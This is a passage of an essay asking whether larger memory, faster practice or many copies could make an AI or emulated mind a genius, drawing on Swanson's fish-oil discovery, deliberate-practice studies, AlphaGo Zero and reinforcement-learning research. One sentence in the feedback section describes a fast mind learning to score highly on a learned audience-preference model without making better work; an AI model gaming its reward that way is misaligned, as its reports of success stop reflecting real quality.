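Ruelle (2013) argues in *Post-Human Mathematics* that limited short-term memory has shaped human mathematics. People can hold only about seven digits in short-term memory, so mathematicians write in units of a few lines, whereas a computer could handle 100,000 pages. Definitions help keep the units short, because an author can write "compact group" instead of explaining the idea each time. A creative computer wouldn't need such short units, and might prove a theorem that has no reasonably brief translation into human language. Mathematicians might still accept the theorem as important if it implied conjectures they could understand.

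A larger memory could hinder genius as well as help it. Some of the most influential ideas in mathematics are definitions, and a mind that could hold 100,000 pages at once would have less reason to invent them. It would still have some, because a short theorem can have an extremely long proof, and reusing earlier results saves work for any mind. But Ruelle fears that efficient machine thinking might have no structure that people could recognise. If genius means changing what others in a field do, producing theorems that nobody else can read would be unlikely to count.

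### A mind that can explain anything

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch disputes the astrophysicist Martin Rees's suggestion that parts of reality might be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. If our brains lack only speed and memory, Deutsch argues, we can make up for it with computers, as we have long done with pencil and paper. If they lack something that no such aid could supply, he thinks Rees's suggestion amounts to saying that the world is not explicable, which he compares to believing in the supernatural.

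On this view, people are "universal explainers", able to create any explanation that anyone could create. Fallible Pieces' *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism*, a sympathetic account, says that there is only one type of person and that the only limits are memory and processing speed, "which can always be added on". If that is right, the average programmer already has the same kind of mind as Newton, and the laboratory can buy any extra memory or speed she needs.

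The second half of Deutsch's argument has a gap. A fact that only non-human minds could explain need not be supernatural. People also can't check whether they can grasp every explanation, because nobody can list the explanations that no human can think of.

Even if Deutsch is right that human minds can reach every explanation, we still don't know how long it takes to find one. Suppose one scientist has a one-in-ten chance each year of finding a certain theory, and another has a one-in-10,000 chance. Given unlimited time, both will find it, so both count as universal. Over a 40-year career, the first has a 98.5 per cent chance and the second has a 0.4 per cent chance. If the second ran a thousand times faster, her chance would rise to about 98 per cent. If her yearly chance were one in 10^30, no practical hardware would help. So if Deutsch is right, some amount of amplification would be enough,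 but we can't tell from his claim how much. Extra memory would help the second scientist only if it raised her yearly chance.

Deutsch quotes Einstein's remark that he and his pencil were cleverer than he was alone, but a pencil mostly lets a person store more. The programmer could fill a notebook with ten thousand equations, but to see how three of them are related, she would still have to know which three to look up and hold them all in mind at once.

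### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

The best real example of what a larger memory might add comes from medicine. In 1986, Don Swanson suggested that fish oil might help treat Raynaud's syndrome, a disorder that restricts blood flow to the fingers and toes. *EpiphaNet*, which describes a later tool for finding such connections, explains that he combined findings from two groups of papers. A few papers on Raynaud's reported that patients had unusually thick blood and unusually stiff red blood cells. Other papers, which did not mention Raynaud's in their titles, reported that fish oil made blood thinner and red cells more flexible.

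He called this kind of finding "undiscovered public knowledge". According to *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining*, he later found several other overlooked links, including one between magnesium and migraine, although he was a mathematician and information scientist with no medical training.

DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah tested the idea in *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989). They randomly assigned 32 patients to take fish oil or olive oil, then cooled their hands and timed how long an attack took to begin. After six weeks of fish oil, the median time had risen from 31.3 to 46.5 minutes. Among patients whose Raynaud's had no underlying disease, the researchers could no longer trigger an attack in five of the 11 who took fish oil, compared with one of the nine who took olive oil. Patients whose Raynaud's came from another disease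 did not benefit. The trial was small, but it supported a prediction that Swanson had made entirely from other people's papers.

Anyone who remembered both sets of papers would have had all the parts of this discovery, but also the parts of an enormous number of other ideas. Wren (2004), in *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships*, used a computer to scan 12.9 million medical records, mostly titles and abstracts, for 112,805 genes, drugs, diseases and other items. Linking the items that appeared together gave about 10.9 million direct links. Some items, such as "blood", have so many links that almost any two items in the network share at least one neighbour. Indirect connections like Swanson's are therefore very common, and the hard part is judging which are worth a closer look.

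Wren then checked how highly Swanson's discoveries would rank. When the program sorted candidates by the number of neighbours they shared with the disease, fish oil came 1,025th for Raynaud's and magnesium came 166th for migraine. The top of the list was mostly vague terms such as "females" and "development". A measure that gave more weight to specific links produced more sensible lists but moved fish oil down to 1,512th and magnesium to 458th. A better ranking method might do much more, and today's language models can read the papers instead of counting words. Still, a mind that had memorised all those records would have faced the same list and needed good judgement to pick out fish oil.

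Swanson didn't need an unusual memory, because he could search a database of titles. His discovery changed medicine very little. Wren searched for later work on fish oil and Raynaud's and found only five papers, three of which were about text mining. But Swanson's method started a new field of research, according to *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow*. His most creative idea may have been that such connections were there to be found, and he didn't get that idea by combining the contents of two sets of papers.

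### People who remember almost everything

People with better working memory tend to be more intelligent. In 2005, Phillip Ackerman, Margaret Beier and Mary Boyle combined many studies and estimated that the correlation between working memory and general intelligence was about 0.48. Michael Kane, David Hambrick and Andrew Conway reanalysed some of the data that year and put the correlation with reasoning ability at 0.72. By these estimates, working memory would statistically account for between about a quarter and a half of the differences between people in these abilities.

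This doesn't mean that enlarging someone's workspace would make her more intelligent, since something else, such as the ability to control attention, could improve both. Memory training might test this. In 2016, Monica Melby-Lervåg, Thomas Redick and Charles Hulme reviewed 87 publications on it and found that people who trained got better at similar memory tasks. They found no convincing evidence that training improved reasoning, reading or arithmetic more than spending the time on another activity did.

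However, training may never have enlarged the workspace. In 1980, Anders Ericsson, William Chase and Steve Faloon described a student who practised repeating strings of digits for about 230 hours and increased his limit from seven digits to 79. He was a keen runner and had learned to group the digits into familiar running times. When the researchers gave him letters instead, he could remember only about six, so his workspace seems to have stayed the same size. A laboratory that edited the programmer's working memory directly would be trying something no human experiment has tested.

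Some people do have very large memories. The psychologist Alexander Luria studied the Russian journalist Solomon Shereshevsky for decades and described him in *The Mind of a Mnemonist* (1968). Shereshevsky could recite long tables of numbers years after seeing them. But when Luria showed him a table whose rows ran 1234, 2345, 3456 and so on, he memorised it as a picture, digit by digit, and didn't notice the pattern. He also found poetry difficult, because each word called up a vivid image that got in the way of the meaning. He ended up performing feats of memory on stage.

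Other people have highly superior autobiographical memory, and can say what they did on almost any date since childhood. But they do about as well as anyone else on most standard memory tests, and Lawrence Patihis and colleagues found in 2013 that they form false memories as easily as other people. Researchers haven't reported that they are exceptionally creative.

These cases show that an enormous memory is not enough for genius, but they are poor evidence that it doesn't help. Suppose one person in 100,000 is a genius, and exceptional memory makes genius a hundred times more likely. Among a hundred people with such memories, the chance of finding even one genius would still be only about one in ten. Shereshevsky's case is more informative than the numbers because it suggests how too much detail could do harm. A person has to ignore most of the differences between the rows of the table to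 notice that each row begins one digit higher than the last.

### Patel's question

Language models have both kinds of memory. They store what they learn in training in billions of numerical parameters. Their workspace is the context window, the text that a model can take into account at one time. By 2023, the store already covered far more than anyone could read in a lifetime. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei that year why models that had memorised nearly the whole of human knowledge hadn't made "a single new connection that has led to a discovery" (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh's Question*, 2025). He argued that even a moderately intelligent person who knew that much would notice that two things caused the same symptom, and see a cure.

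In the interview transcript, Metacast's *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, Amodei replied that he thought models showed "ordinary creativity" but were not yet skilled enough to connect the facts they had. He expected a large store of facts to be most useful in biology, where discoveries depend on knowing many things, and less useful in physics, which requires thinking of a formula. But he admitted he had no real answer for why the models' advantage in knowledge hadn't already led to discoveries. The economist Tyler Cowen had joked in 2023 that the models probably had made such connections and nobody had asked them, but by February 2025 Cowen was less sure.

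Two months later, Patel put the question to the writer Scott Alexander and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *2027 Intelligence Explosion*. Alexander answered that people miss such connections too. Every English speaker knows the words "happy", "hapless", "happen" and "perhaps", but hardly anyone notices that they share an old root meaning luck until they read it in a dictionary. Patel objected that some people do notice. David Anthony saw that languages across India and Europe had related words for "wheel", "cart" and "horse", and concluded that they came from a single group of people, about a decade before there was genetic evidence for it. Alexander replied that Anthony had thought about the problem for years, and that his success came from good rules of thumb for choosing what to compare, plus some luck.

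Patel's other example, a man who connected magnesium deficiency with migraine, supports Alexander. The man was Swanson, who knew much less medicine than a doctor, let alone a language model, but had a good way of searching.

Kokotajlo's explanation was that nobody had trained the models to look for new connections. They had learned mainly by predicting existing text, which does little to reward linking facts that no author has linked. Gwern suggested in *LLM Daydreaming* that models also lack the mind-wandering that people do without trying, and work only on the question they are given. While a person is walking or washing up, her mind keeps drifting between half-forgotten ideas, and now and then a combination of them turns out to be interesting.

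Gwern proposed a remedy in which a program would repeatedly pick two facts from a model's store, prompt the model to look for a connection that wasn't obvious, and have a second model judge the result. Good ideas would go back into the store for use in later combinations. Nearly all the pairs would be useless, so Gwern guessed that this might make an answer up to twenty times more expensive. Goedecke, who had been trying to build a similar system, found that simply giving models two random ideas and asking for connections did not work very well. The proposal also depends on the second model being able to tell deep connections from superficial ones such as puns, which would otherwise fill the store.

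By November 2026, Patel had changed his mind. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) recalls his old question and writes that AI now does this kind of "search-and-match discovery" on hundreds of important problems in mathematics. Earlier in the year he had expected superintelligence to take at least most of a decade. The progress in mathematics was a major reason he now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030.

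The models of 2023 had already memorised an enormous amount, so the size of their memory is unlikely to be the main thing that changed. They became much better at reasoning, and in mathematics bad ideas can be reliably rejected by checking whether the proof works. Wren's list of candidates for Raynaud's lacked that kind of filter. Newer models also know more than older ones, so the comparison doesn't fully separate reasoning from memory. But it fits a point Patel made to Alexander and Kokotajlo in 2025, that if the models were missing general intelligence, gaining it would suddenly make everything they had memorised useful. A large memory would then multiply the value of good judgement, but do little for a mind without it.

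Patel also discusses an objection by the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that current systems can ask powerful questions or open up profound new areas of mathematics. Patel agrees that AI has progressed most on problems whose answers are easy to check, but replies that it has solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics, without having those abilities. Both may be right, because connecting known ideas can be enough to settle a famous question, but in Boden's terms that is combination and exploration, and Ord is asking about transformation.

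### Long inputs and lasting memories

A model's workspace can now hold the text of many books, but a model doesn't necessarily use it all well. Ali Modarressi and colleagues tested this in 2025 with a benchmark called NoLiMa. They hid a sentence in a long text and asked a question that shared no important words with it. For example, the sentence said that a character named Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question asked which character had been to Dresden. To answer, a model had to recall that the opera house is in Dresden. GPT-4o, one of the best models they tested, answered 99.3 per cent of questions correctly with short texts, but only 69.7 per cent when the text was 32,000 tokens long. Most of the others lost more than half their accuracy.

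This is a small version of Swanson's problem, because the model has to connect a fact in front of it to a stored fact without a shared word to guide it. GPT-4o came out in 2024, so we can't judge today's best models by its scores. The scores do show that the size of a workspace is separate from the ability to notice relations inside it, so the programmer could have room for a thousand books and still overlook the sentence that mattered.

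Keeping memories from one task to the next is a further problem. In LongMemEval, another benchmark of the same period, Di Wu and colleagues tested chat assistants and long-context models with 500 questions about details scattered through long series of conversations. The models' accuracy fell by about 30 per cent. Gwern compared models whose parameters no longer change to people with anterograde amnesia, who can't form new memories, and knew of no such person who had ever produced a major new idea. He thought this inability alone might explain the lack of discoveries.

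The results in mathematics count against that explanation. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel maintains that models still lack basic learning abilities, yet they have solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. A proof may take only a few days, and a model can keep everything it has to remember in its workspace or notes until it finishes. Patel says GPT-6 "can solve Millennium Prize problems, but it can't be my video editor". A good editor remembers which cuts worked in earlier episodes and gradually learns what the host likes, and much of this never gets written down. The copied programmer could at least learn in this way, because her brain would go on learning as the original does, and a larger memory would give her room for the results of centuries of practice.

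## Whether faster practice can train a genius

Those centuries of practice might do more for the programmer than speed or memory alone. People reach mastery through thousands of hours of practice, and a mind running at 2,500 times normal speed could complete 10,000 hours of it in four. The laboratory could then copy the practised mind, and every copy would begin with the same skill. If practice makes a genius, the laboratory could produce as many geniuses as its computers could run.

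Copying is the safest part of this argument. Copying a neural network's parameters copies what it has learned, and the same should be true of an emulated brain. The weaker parts are the claims that enough practice produces mastery in anyone, and that mastery leads to genius.

### How much practice explains

The best-known evidence comes from Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Römer (1993), in *The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance*. They asked violin students at a music academy in Berlin to estimate how much they had practised alone at each age. By 18, the best students had averaged about 7,400 hours, good students about 5,300, and students training to be music teachers about 3,400. They concluded that differences in deliberate practice, meaning effortful activities designed to improve performance, largely account for differences in how well people eventually perform,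 even among the elite.

In *The role of deliberate practice in expert performance*, Macnamara and Maitra (2019) repeated the violin study, this time with interviewers who didn't know which group each student belonged to. The weakest group had again practised least, but the best violinists had practised no more than the good ones. According to Inside the Arts' *Revisiting Deliberate Practice* (2019), practice accounted for 26 per cent of the differences in ability, compared with 48 per cent in the original study.

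The share of variance in performance that practice explains also depends on the field. *Deliberate practice and performance in music, games, sports, education, and professions* (Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald, 2014) combined the results of many earlier studies. Deliberate practice explained 26 per cent of the variance in games, 21 per cent in music, 18 per cent in sports, 4 per cent in education and less than 1 per cent in professions. The overall figure was about 12 per cent, according to Princeton University's *Becoming an expert takes more than practice* (2014). A share of 26 per cent corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5 between practice and performance, and 1 per cent to a correlation of 0.1.

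Ericsson (2016) objected to a later analysis of sports by the same group. He argued that nine of its 52 estimates did not measure practice alone, and that it left out two studies with correlations of 0.87 and 0.92. Both correlations came from comparing two separate groups of athletes, which can make a relationship look stronger than it is across the full range of ability. But he was right that the answer depends heavily on what counts as practice.

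These percentages describe differences among people, so we can't use them to predict what a thousand lifetimes of practice would do for a mind. If every violinist had practised for 10,000 hours, practice would explain none of the differences between them, yet none of them could have played well without it. In 2007, Fernand Gobet and Guillermo Campitelli found that the practice of master-level chess players ranged from just over 3,000 hours to more than 23,000. A person might need an extra decade or two to make up that difference, while the programmer, at 2,500 times normal speed, would need eight hours. Speed could therefore help a slow learner a great deal, but only while she keeps improving.

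### Champions who started slowly

The very best performers may also practise differently from those just below them. *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (Güllich, Barth and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 19 datasets covering 34,839 top adult performers, including Nobel laureates, Olympic champions, chess players and composers. Young stars and adult stars were mostly different people. In sport, 82 per cent of those who competed internationally as juniors never did so as adults, and 72 per cent of those who competed internationally as adults had not done so as juniors. These figures imply that only about one in eight of the athletes who competed internationally at either age did so at both.

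Early success still strongly predicts adult success. International juniors' odds of reaching international level as adults were about 49 times higher than those of everyone else in their sport. Most adult stars come from the second group only because it is so much larger.

World-class athletes had practised their main sport less than national-class athletes had, and had practised other sports more. On average, they had played two other sports over nine years of childhood and adolescence. Nobel laureates in the sciences had likewise worked in more fields than winners of national awards, and their early work gained influence more slowly than that of nominees who never won. In a comparison of only 24 chess players, those ranked in the world's top three peaked 48 Elo points above those ranked fourth to tenth, but had been 62 points below them at age 14.

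Güllich and colleagues suggest that people who try several fields are more likely to find one that suits them, that variety makes people better learners, and that less intense early training reduces injury and burnout. The laboratory could provide all three benefits. Copies of the programmer could each try a different field, she could practise as many subjects as she liked, and software can't be physically injured. If the review is right, she should avoid drilling a single skill at enormous speed, but she could still reach the highest level through practice.

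However, the review may not show even that, because it compares only people who succeeded. Michel Nivard, a researcher quoted in Punditokraterne's *Selektions bias* (2025), argues that early and adult performance are positively related in the population and that looking only at the elite reverses the relationship.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that 1,000 young athletes train in one sport and another 1,000 train in several. In each group, ten athletes have great talent (worth ten points), 90 have good talent (worth five) and the rest have none. Training in one sport adds two points. An athlete needs seven points to be national class and ten to be world class. The 90 good specialists become national class, but the 90 good generalists stay at five points, too few to appear in the data. All 20 of the most talented athletes become world class, and half of them are generalists.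 A researcher would find that every national-class athlete had specialised but only half of the world-class athletes had, and might conclude that specialising holds people back, although it added two points to every specialist's score.

Güllich and colleagues consider two other statistical explanations, the narrow range of ability among champions and the tendency of extreme scores to become less extreme, but argue that neither explains why a relationship would reverse direction. But selection like that in the example can reverse it. *Studying the Best Can Mislead*, a preprint, reports the same effect in simulations and in data from chess and athletics.

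Evidence about individual careers is harder to explain away like this. Güllich and colleagues cite a study by Lu Liu and colleagues of more than 26,000 scientists, artists and film directors. It found that hot streaks, in which someone produces several high-impact works close together, usually followed years of work in other subjects or styles. The study compares people with their own earlier selves, so its result doesn't depend on who specialised enough to join the elite. The finding suggests that variety may help creative work in particular, though it doesn't prove that variety caused the streaks.

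### Skill at a known task and making something new

*Creative Development as Acquired Expertise* (Simonton, 2000) argues that creativity is more than a practised skill. Experts usually make their skills automatic through repetition, whereas creators have to avoid repeating themselves. The paper contrasts a gymnast, whom judges admire for repeating the same flawless routine at every competition, with a novelist, whom nobody admires for writing the same novel again and again. Creators also have to avoid being so original that nobody understands them.

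Creators also get poor feedback. A tennis player sees at once where the ball landed, but a composer who hears the audience boo can't tell which of a thousand decisions caused it. Critics may disagree with audiences and with one another, and later generations may reverse the verdict. Simonton reports that the ratio of successes to attempts fluctuates more or less at random over a typical creative career. It should rise if creators learned from their attempts as tennis players do. However, creators may take on harder projects as they improve, so a constant success rate could hide some progress.

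The time creators need also varies widely. In Simonton's earlier study of 120 classical composers, the most eminent had composed for fewer years before making their first lasting contribution. Composers took nearly ten years on average to produce their first major works, but the standard deviation was almost as large and the range exceeded three decades, according to The Creativity Post's *Creativity Is Much More Than 10,000 Hours of Deliberate Practice*.

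Simonton (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review That's 30 Years Overdue*, separates two advantages that exceptional creators tend to have. They acquire expertise faster, and they achieve more with the expertise they have. Running the programmer faster would make up for slow learning, but if she gets less out of the same expertise than Newton did, she could learn everything he knew and still not write the *Principia*.

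Simonton studied 911 operas by 59 composers to test how experience affects creative success. Measures of musical experience predicted between 14 and 20 per cent of the differences in the operas' success. Operas tended to be more successful the more music of all kinds the composer had written, but less successful the more operas the composer had already written. Pietro Mascagni's first opera, *Cavalleria rusticana*, for example, was his best, and audiences eventually booed his later ones. Simonton suggests that too much of one kind of work makes composers inflexible, while working in several forms helps them.

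Selection may explain some of this too. The study included only composers with at least one opera in the standard repertoire. A composer who wrote a single opera was therefore included only if it succeeded, while one who wrote 50 could fail with 49 of them. This makes early operas look more successful than they would in a study of all composers. But the decline also appeared among the 11 most prolific composers, who wrote half the operas, so selection is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

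### Hundreds of careers at the Go board

In one field, the board game Go, a machine has already done roughly what the argument proposes. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that learned Go by playing against itself. It started with only the rules and a neural network with random parameters.

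For any position, the network gives a probability *p* for each possible move and a number *v* that predicts the winner. Before choosing a move, the program runs 1,600 simulations of how play might continue, which takes about 0.4 seconds. This search produces a new set of move probabilities, π, that usually favour much stronger moves. At the end of the game, the program records the result *z* as +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. It then adjusts the network's parameters, θ, to reduce

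(*z* − *v*)² − Σ π log *p* + *c*‖θ‖².

The first part is small if the network predicted the right winner. The second, a sum over all possible moves, is small if the network's move probabilities were close to those from the search. The third keeps the parameters from growing too large, and the constant *c* sets how strongly it does this. The adjusted network then guides a better search, which produces stronger games for the network to learn from.

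After training for three days on 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. A larger version, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, won 89 games to 11 against a program that had beaten top professionals 60–0. That program had the same basic design but also used human games. Someone who played five games a day for 50 years would play about 91,000 games, so the longer run included as many games as nearly 320 such careers.

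The practice improved the network's judgement as well as the program's results. Without search, playing only the move it rated most likely, the network scored 3,055 on the Elo scale, close to the 3,144 of the AlphaGo version that beat the European champion in 2015 using search. AlphaGo Zero also rediscovered professionals' corner sequences, then came to prefer previously unknown variations. A second network that learned from human games was better at predicting experts' moves but worse at playing. So fast practice can produce originality, at least in a game whose rules determine the winner.

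But the result also depended on the kind of mind that was practising. Silver and colleagues trained four networks with different designs on the same set of games. A newer type of network raised the program's rating by more than 600 points. Using one network to choose moves and predict winners, instead of two, added about 600 more, partly because it made computing more efficient. A player rated 1,200 points higher than an opponent can expect to score 99.9 per cent, so two minds could study the same games and differ greatly in skill.

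### Practising on problems with known answers

Reasoning models practise in a similar way on mathematics and programming problems. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer. A verifier, which reliably distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, then gives it a reward of 1 or 0. For mathematics, the verifier may compare the answer with a known solution, and for programming it may run the code on a set of tests. Training then makes the words that led to correct answers more likely and those that led to wrong answers less likely.

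In a common version called GRPO, the model attempts each problem several times. Attempt *i*, with reward *r*ᵢ, counts towards the adjustment in proportion to

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the rewards) / (standard deviation of the rewards).

If two of eight attempts succeed, each success gets about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all eight fail, the rewards are the same, so every attempt gets zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has less than a 1 per cent chance of solving it in eight. AlphaGo Zero didn't have this difficulty, because every game it played against itself had a winner, however badly both sides played.

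This is a serious obstacle to training a genius, because the programmer can learn from problems she sometimes solves, but she almost never solves the ones that would make her a genius. She needs partial results that someone can score, or a series of easier problems leading up to the hard ones.

### New abilities or better odds

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether this kind of practice gives models new abilities or only makes them more reliable at what they could already do. They had models attempt each problem many times before and after training. The table shows results for a seven-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems it had not been trained on.

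| Stage of training | Solved on a single attempt | Solved at least once in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| After 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| After 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| After 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Practice nearly tripled the model's success on a single attempt, but slightly reduced the number of problems it could solve at all. Of 30 problems from the AIME mathematics competition, the untrained model solved 23 at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of them among those 23. The pattern was similar in programming, except that the trained model solved one problem the untrained one had missed.

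Some correct answers could be lucky guesses, so Yue and colleagues read the untrained model's reasoning on the hardest AIME problems it had solved. In five of the six clear cases, at least one attempt had reached the answer by valid reasoning. They concluded that the training mostly taught the model to choose well among solutions it could already produce. They argue this is because a language model has so many possible sentences to choose from that it must rely on what it learned from existing text to produce anything sensible. That keeps it close to familiar reasoning, whereas AlphaGo Zero could learn starting from random moves.

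Yue and colleagues found that distillation, in which a small model learns from a stronger model's worked solutions, did let the small model solve more problems. But the laboratory could turn the programmer into a genius this way only if it already had a genius to teach her.

Xumeng Wen and colleagues disputed these conclusions in 2025, arguing that untrained models get too much credit for correct answers with faulty reasoning. When they counted only correct answers with sound reasoning, as judged by another model, the trained model stayed ahead even after many attempts. This result conflicts with the check by Yue and colleagues, which was done by hand but covered very few problems.

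In the same year, Mingjie Liu and colleagues at the chip company Nvidia trained a small model for much longer, more than 2,000 steps, on mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles. The trained model succeeded on some tasks that the original model failed no matter how many attempts it had. On some mathematics tests, however, they saw the same narrowing as Yue and colleagues.

Lifan Yuan and colleagues designed a cleaner test, also in 2025. They first taught a model a set of invented operations on strings of letters, then rewarded it for correctly applying two in a row. It learned to do this and could then apply longer chains than it had practised. Training the model to imitate correct examples did not have the same effect. In Boden's terms this is combination, since the model learned to put old skills together.

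*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) takes the opposite position to Yue and colleagues and proposes a curriculum, which is a chosen order for a model's practice problems.

The two sides may be closer than they seem, because becoming more reliable at small steps can amount to a new ability on a long task. Suppose a proof takes ten steps, and a model gets each step right one time in ten. It will complete the proof about once in ten billion attempts. If practice raises its success on each step to nine in ten, it will succeed about 35 per cent of the time. The model could already get every step right some of the time before practice, but nobody would have said it could prove the theorem. Yue and colleagues themselves note that even random text would contain a correct solution, given an astronomical number of attempts. Whether an ability is new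 therefore depends partly on how many attempts we allow.

Yue and colleagues tested models with at most 32 billion parameters, and most of the training runs were short. Their result doesn't establish a general limit on what trained models can do, given the later successes in mathematics that changed Patel's mind. But the newer models differ in size and in what they learned before this training, so their success doesn't show how much of the improvement came from practice.

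### Feedback, and a mind that changes

Practice helps most when feedback is quick and accurate, as it is in Go or with a proof checker. An opera composer may wait years for a verdict that later audiences overturn. Researchers could train a program to predict what audiences will like, and a fast mind could practise using those predictions as feedback. But the program would have learned from existing taste, and with enough practice the mind would get better at getting high scores from the program, which might not be the same as writing a great opera.

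Practice must also change the mind. A language model whose parameters are fixed can still use its notes, but without them it starts its millionth attempt at a problem from the same place as its first, so running it faster gives it more attempts but no more experience.

The copied programmer would keep learning, and she would get plenty of quick feedback by running her code to see whether it works. After an afternoon of practice at high speed, she might be one of the best programmers alive. But she might still have no idea which new programming language people will want in 20 years, because nobody could yet have told her whether her guesses were right.

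## What many copies of one mind can find

Once the programmer has practised, the laboratory could copy her a million times and set every copy to work on the same problem. In the simplest arrangement, the copies work without seeing one another's results, and the laboratory keeps the best result. Copies that cooperate would be more like a scientific community, and might achieve things that separate copies can't. But even separate copies should help if great ideas depend partly on luck, because a million copies would get lucky far more often than one.

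### Masterpieces and total output

Some evidence for luck comes from the careers of great composers. A 1977 study of ten composers, which Simonton summarises in *Abstracts 1-199*, found that they tended to write their major works in the periods when they wrote the most music overall. Simonton's finding that success rates show no steady trend over a career is known as the "equal-odds rule". *Not Quite Equal Odds* explains that, under this rule, successes rise in proportion to attempts. If one composition in ten is a masterpiece, a composer who writes 100 works will have about ten masterpieces, and a hundred copies of her who each write 100 works will have about a thousand between them.

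This assumes that the copies write different works, since a hundred copies of the same symphony count as only one masterpiece. It also assumes that the success rate is above zero. Historians study only composers who wrote something worth remembering, so we can't infer an average person's success rate from those composers' careers.

In *Creativity Over the Lifespan in Classical Composers*, Kozbelt (2004) checked the rule against 6,560 works by 18 composers. Major and minor works tended to come in the same periods, though the correlation was only 0.36. But for most composers, the share of their music rated as masterpieces rose with age, and it fell for none. Kozbelt concluded that composers get better at judging their own ideas. The share also differed greatly between composers. By one list of masterpieces, it was 18 per cent for Handel and 70 per cent for Wagner. So if the laboratory wants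 masterpieces, it matters whom it copies and at what age.

Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, followed 2,887 physicists who had published for at least 20 years and counted the citations each paper received in its first ten years. A physicist's most cited paper was equally likely to come anywhere in the sequence of their papers. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for the first paper he published, while John Fenn did his prize-winning work late in life, after Yale had forced him to retire. *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (2024) found the same random pattern in a large population of scientists, except among academics around the time they get tenure.

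If every paper were a ticket in the same lottery, only the number of tickets would matter, and copying would be an excellent strategy. Sinatra and colleagues tested this idea and rejected it, because the most cited papers came from scientists whose other papers also did well. They replaced it with a model in which the impact of a paper is

*Q* × *p*.

The number *p* is the project's potential, which is a matter of luck and has the same distribution for everyone. Each scientist also has a number *Q*, which for most stays about the same throughout a career.

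A physicist with a *Q* of 1.2 must write at least 100 papers to expect one with 30 citations. A physicist with a *Q* of 10 who writes 100 papers can expect one with 250 citations. Writing twice as many papers would add about seven citations to the first physicist's best paper and more than 50 to the second's. Sinatra and colleagues conclude that a scientist with a low *Q* is very unlikely to "get lucky" by writing more.

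That is true of a single person, who can only write so many papers. A laboratory with a million copies has a better chance. Using the distribution of *p* that Sinatra and colleagues estimated, several thousand copies of the low-*Q* physicist, each writing 100 papers, should produce a best paper about as highly cited as the high-*Q* physicist's. This calculation treats every paper as an independent draw and applies the model far beyond the careers it was built on. It also ignores that hundreds of thousands of extra papers would compete for the same readers. But it does show that making many copies can help even when *Q* is fixed, although a laboratory that could find a high-*Q* physicist to copy would need far fewer of them.

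Researchers disagree about what *Q* measures. *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers* (2026) warns against reading it as ability, since it might reflect a scientist's education, institution or skill at promotion. Sinatra and colleagues acknowledge that their model would look the same in that case. *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) argues that success in science could be completely random, partly because about 80 per cent of citations are copied from other papers' reference lists. If success were pure luck, copies of an average programmer would be as good as copies of anyone else. If *Q* mostly reflects a scientist's position, copies would not inherit it, because a million of them can't all hold a chair at a famous university.

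### The chance that at least one copy succeeds

Suppose that each attempt at a problem has a chance *p* of succeeding, and that the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If *p* is one in 10,000, a thousand copies have a 9.5 per cent chance of solving the problem, 10,000 copies have a 63 per cent chance, and 46,000 copies have a 99 per cent chance. A million copies would all fail only about once in 10^43 tries. If *p* is zero, no number of copies can solve the problem.

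The laboratory cannot easily tell which of these situations it is in. If 10,000 attempts have all failed, *p* may be zero, but it could also be as high as three in 10,000, because even then there would be a 5 per cent chance of all of them failing.

Researchers can test the formula directly on language models, because they can run the same model on the same problem as often as they like. The share of problems that at least one attempt solves is called coverage. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) reports that coverage often keeps rising steadily as the number of attempts grows by a factor of 10,000. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, one model fixed 15.9 per cent of the bugs with one attempt at each and 56 per cent with 250. With 250 attempts, this weaker model exceeded the 43 per cent that the best system had achieved with one.

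The simple formula fails here because it assumes that every bug is equally difficult. If the model had had a 15.9 per cent chance of fixing each bug on every attempt, 250 independent attempts would have fixed practically all of them, but it fixed only 56 per cent. It could fix some bugs easily, while its chance of fixing others was so low that 250 attempts weren't enough.

The same could be true of the programmer and a great discovery. Suppose her way of thinking has a one-in-100 chance of being able to reach the idea at all, and that if it can, each copy succeeds one time in 100. A million copies would then have only a 1 per cent chance of success, because either nearly all of them can find the idea or none can. If each attempt instead had an independent one-in-10,000 chance, which is the same average, a million attempts would almost certainly succeed. The laboratory would do much better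 with a hundred different programmers and a few hundred copies of each.

### The best of many attempts

Most creative work, such as a poem or a theory, varies in quality rather than simply succeeding or failing, so the laboratory wants to know how good the best of *N* attempts will be. If quality follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), the expected best of 100 independent attempts is about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, where a standard deviation measures how widely the attempts vary. The expected best of a million is about 4.9 standard deviations above the average, so making ten thousand times as many attempts less than doubles the gain.

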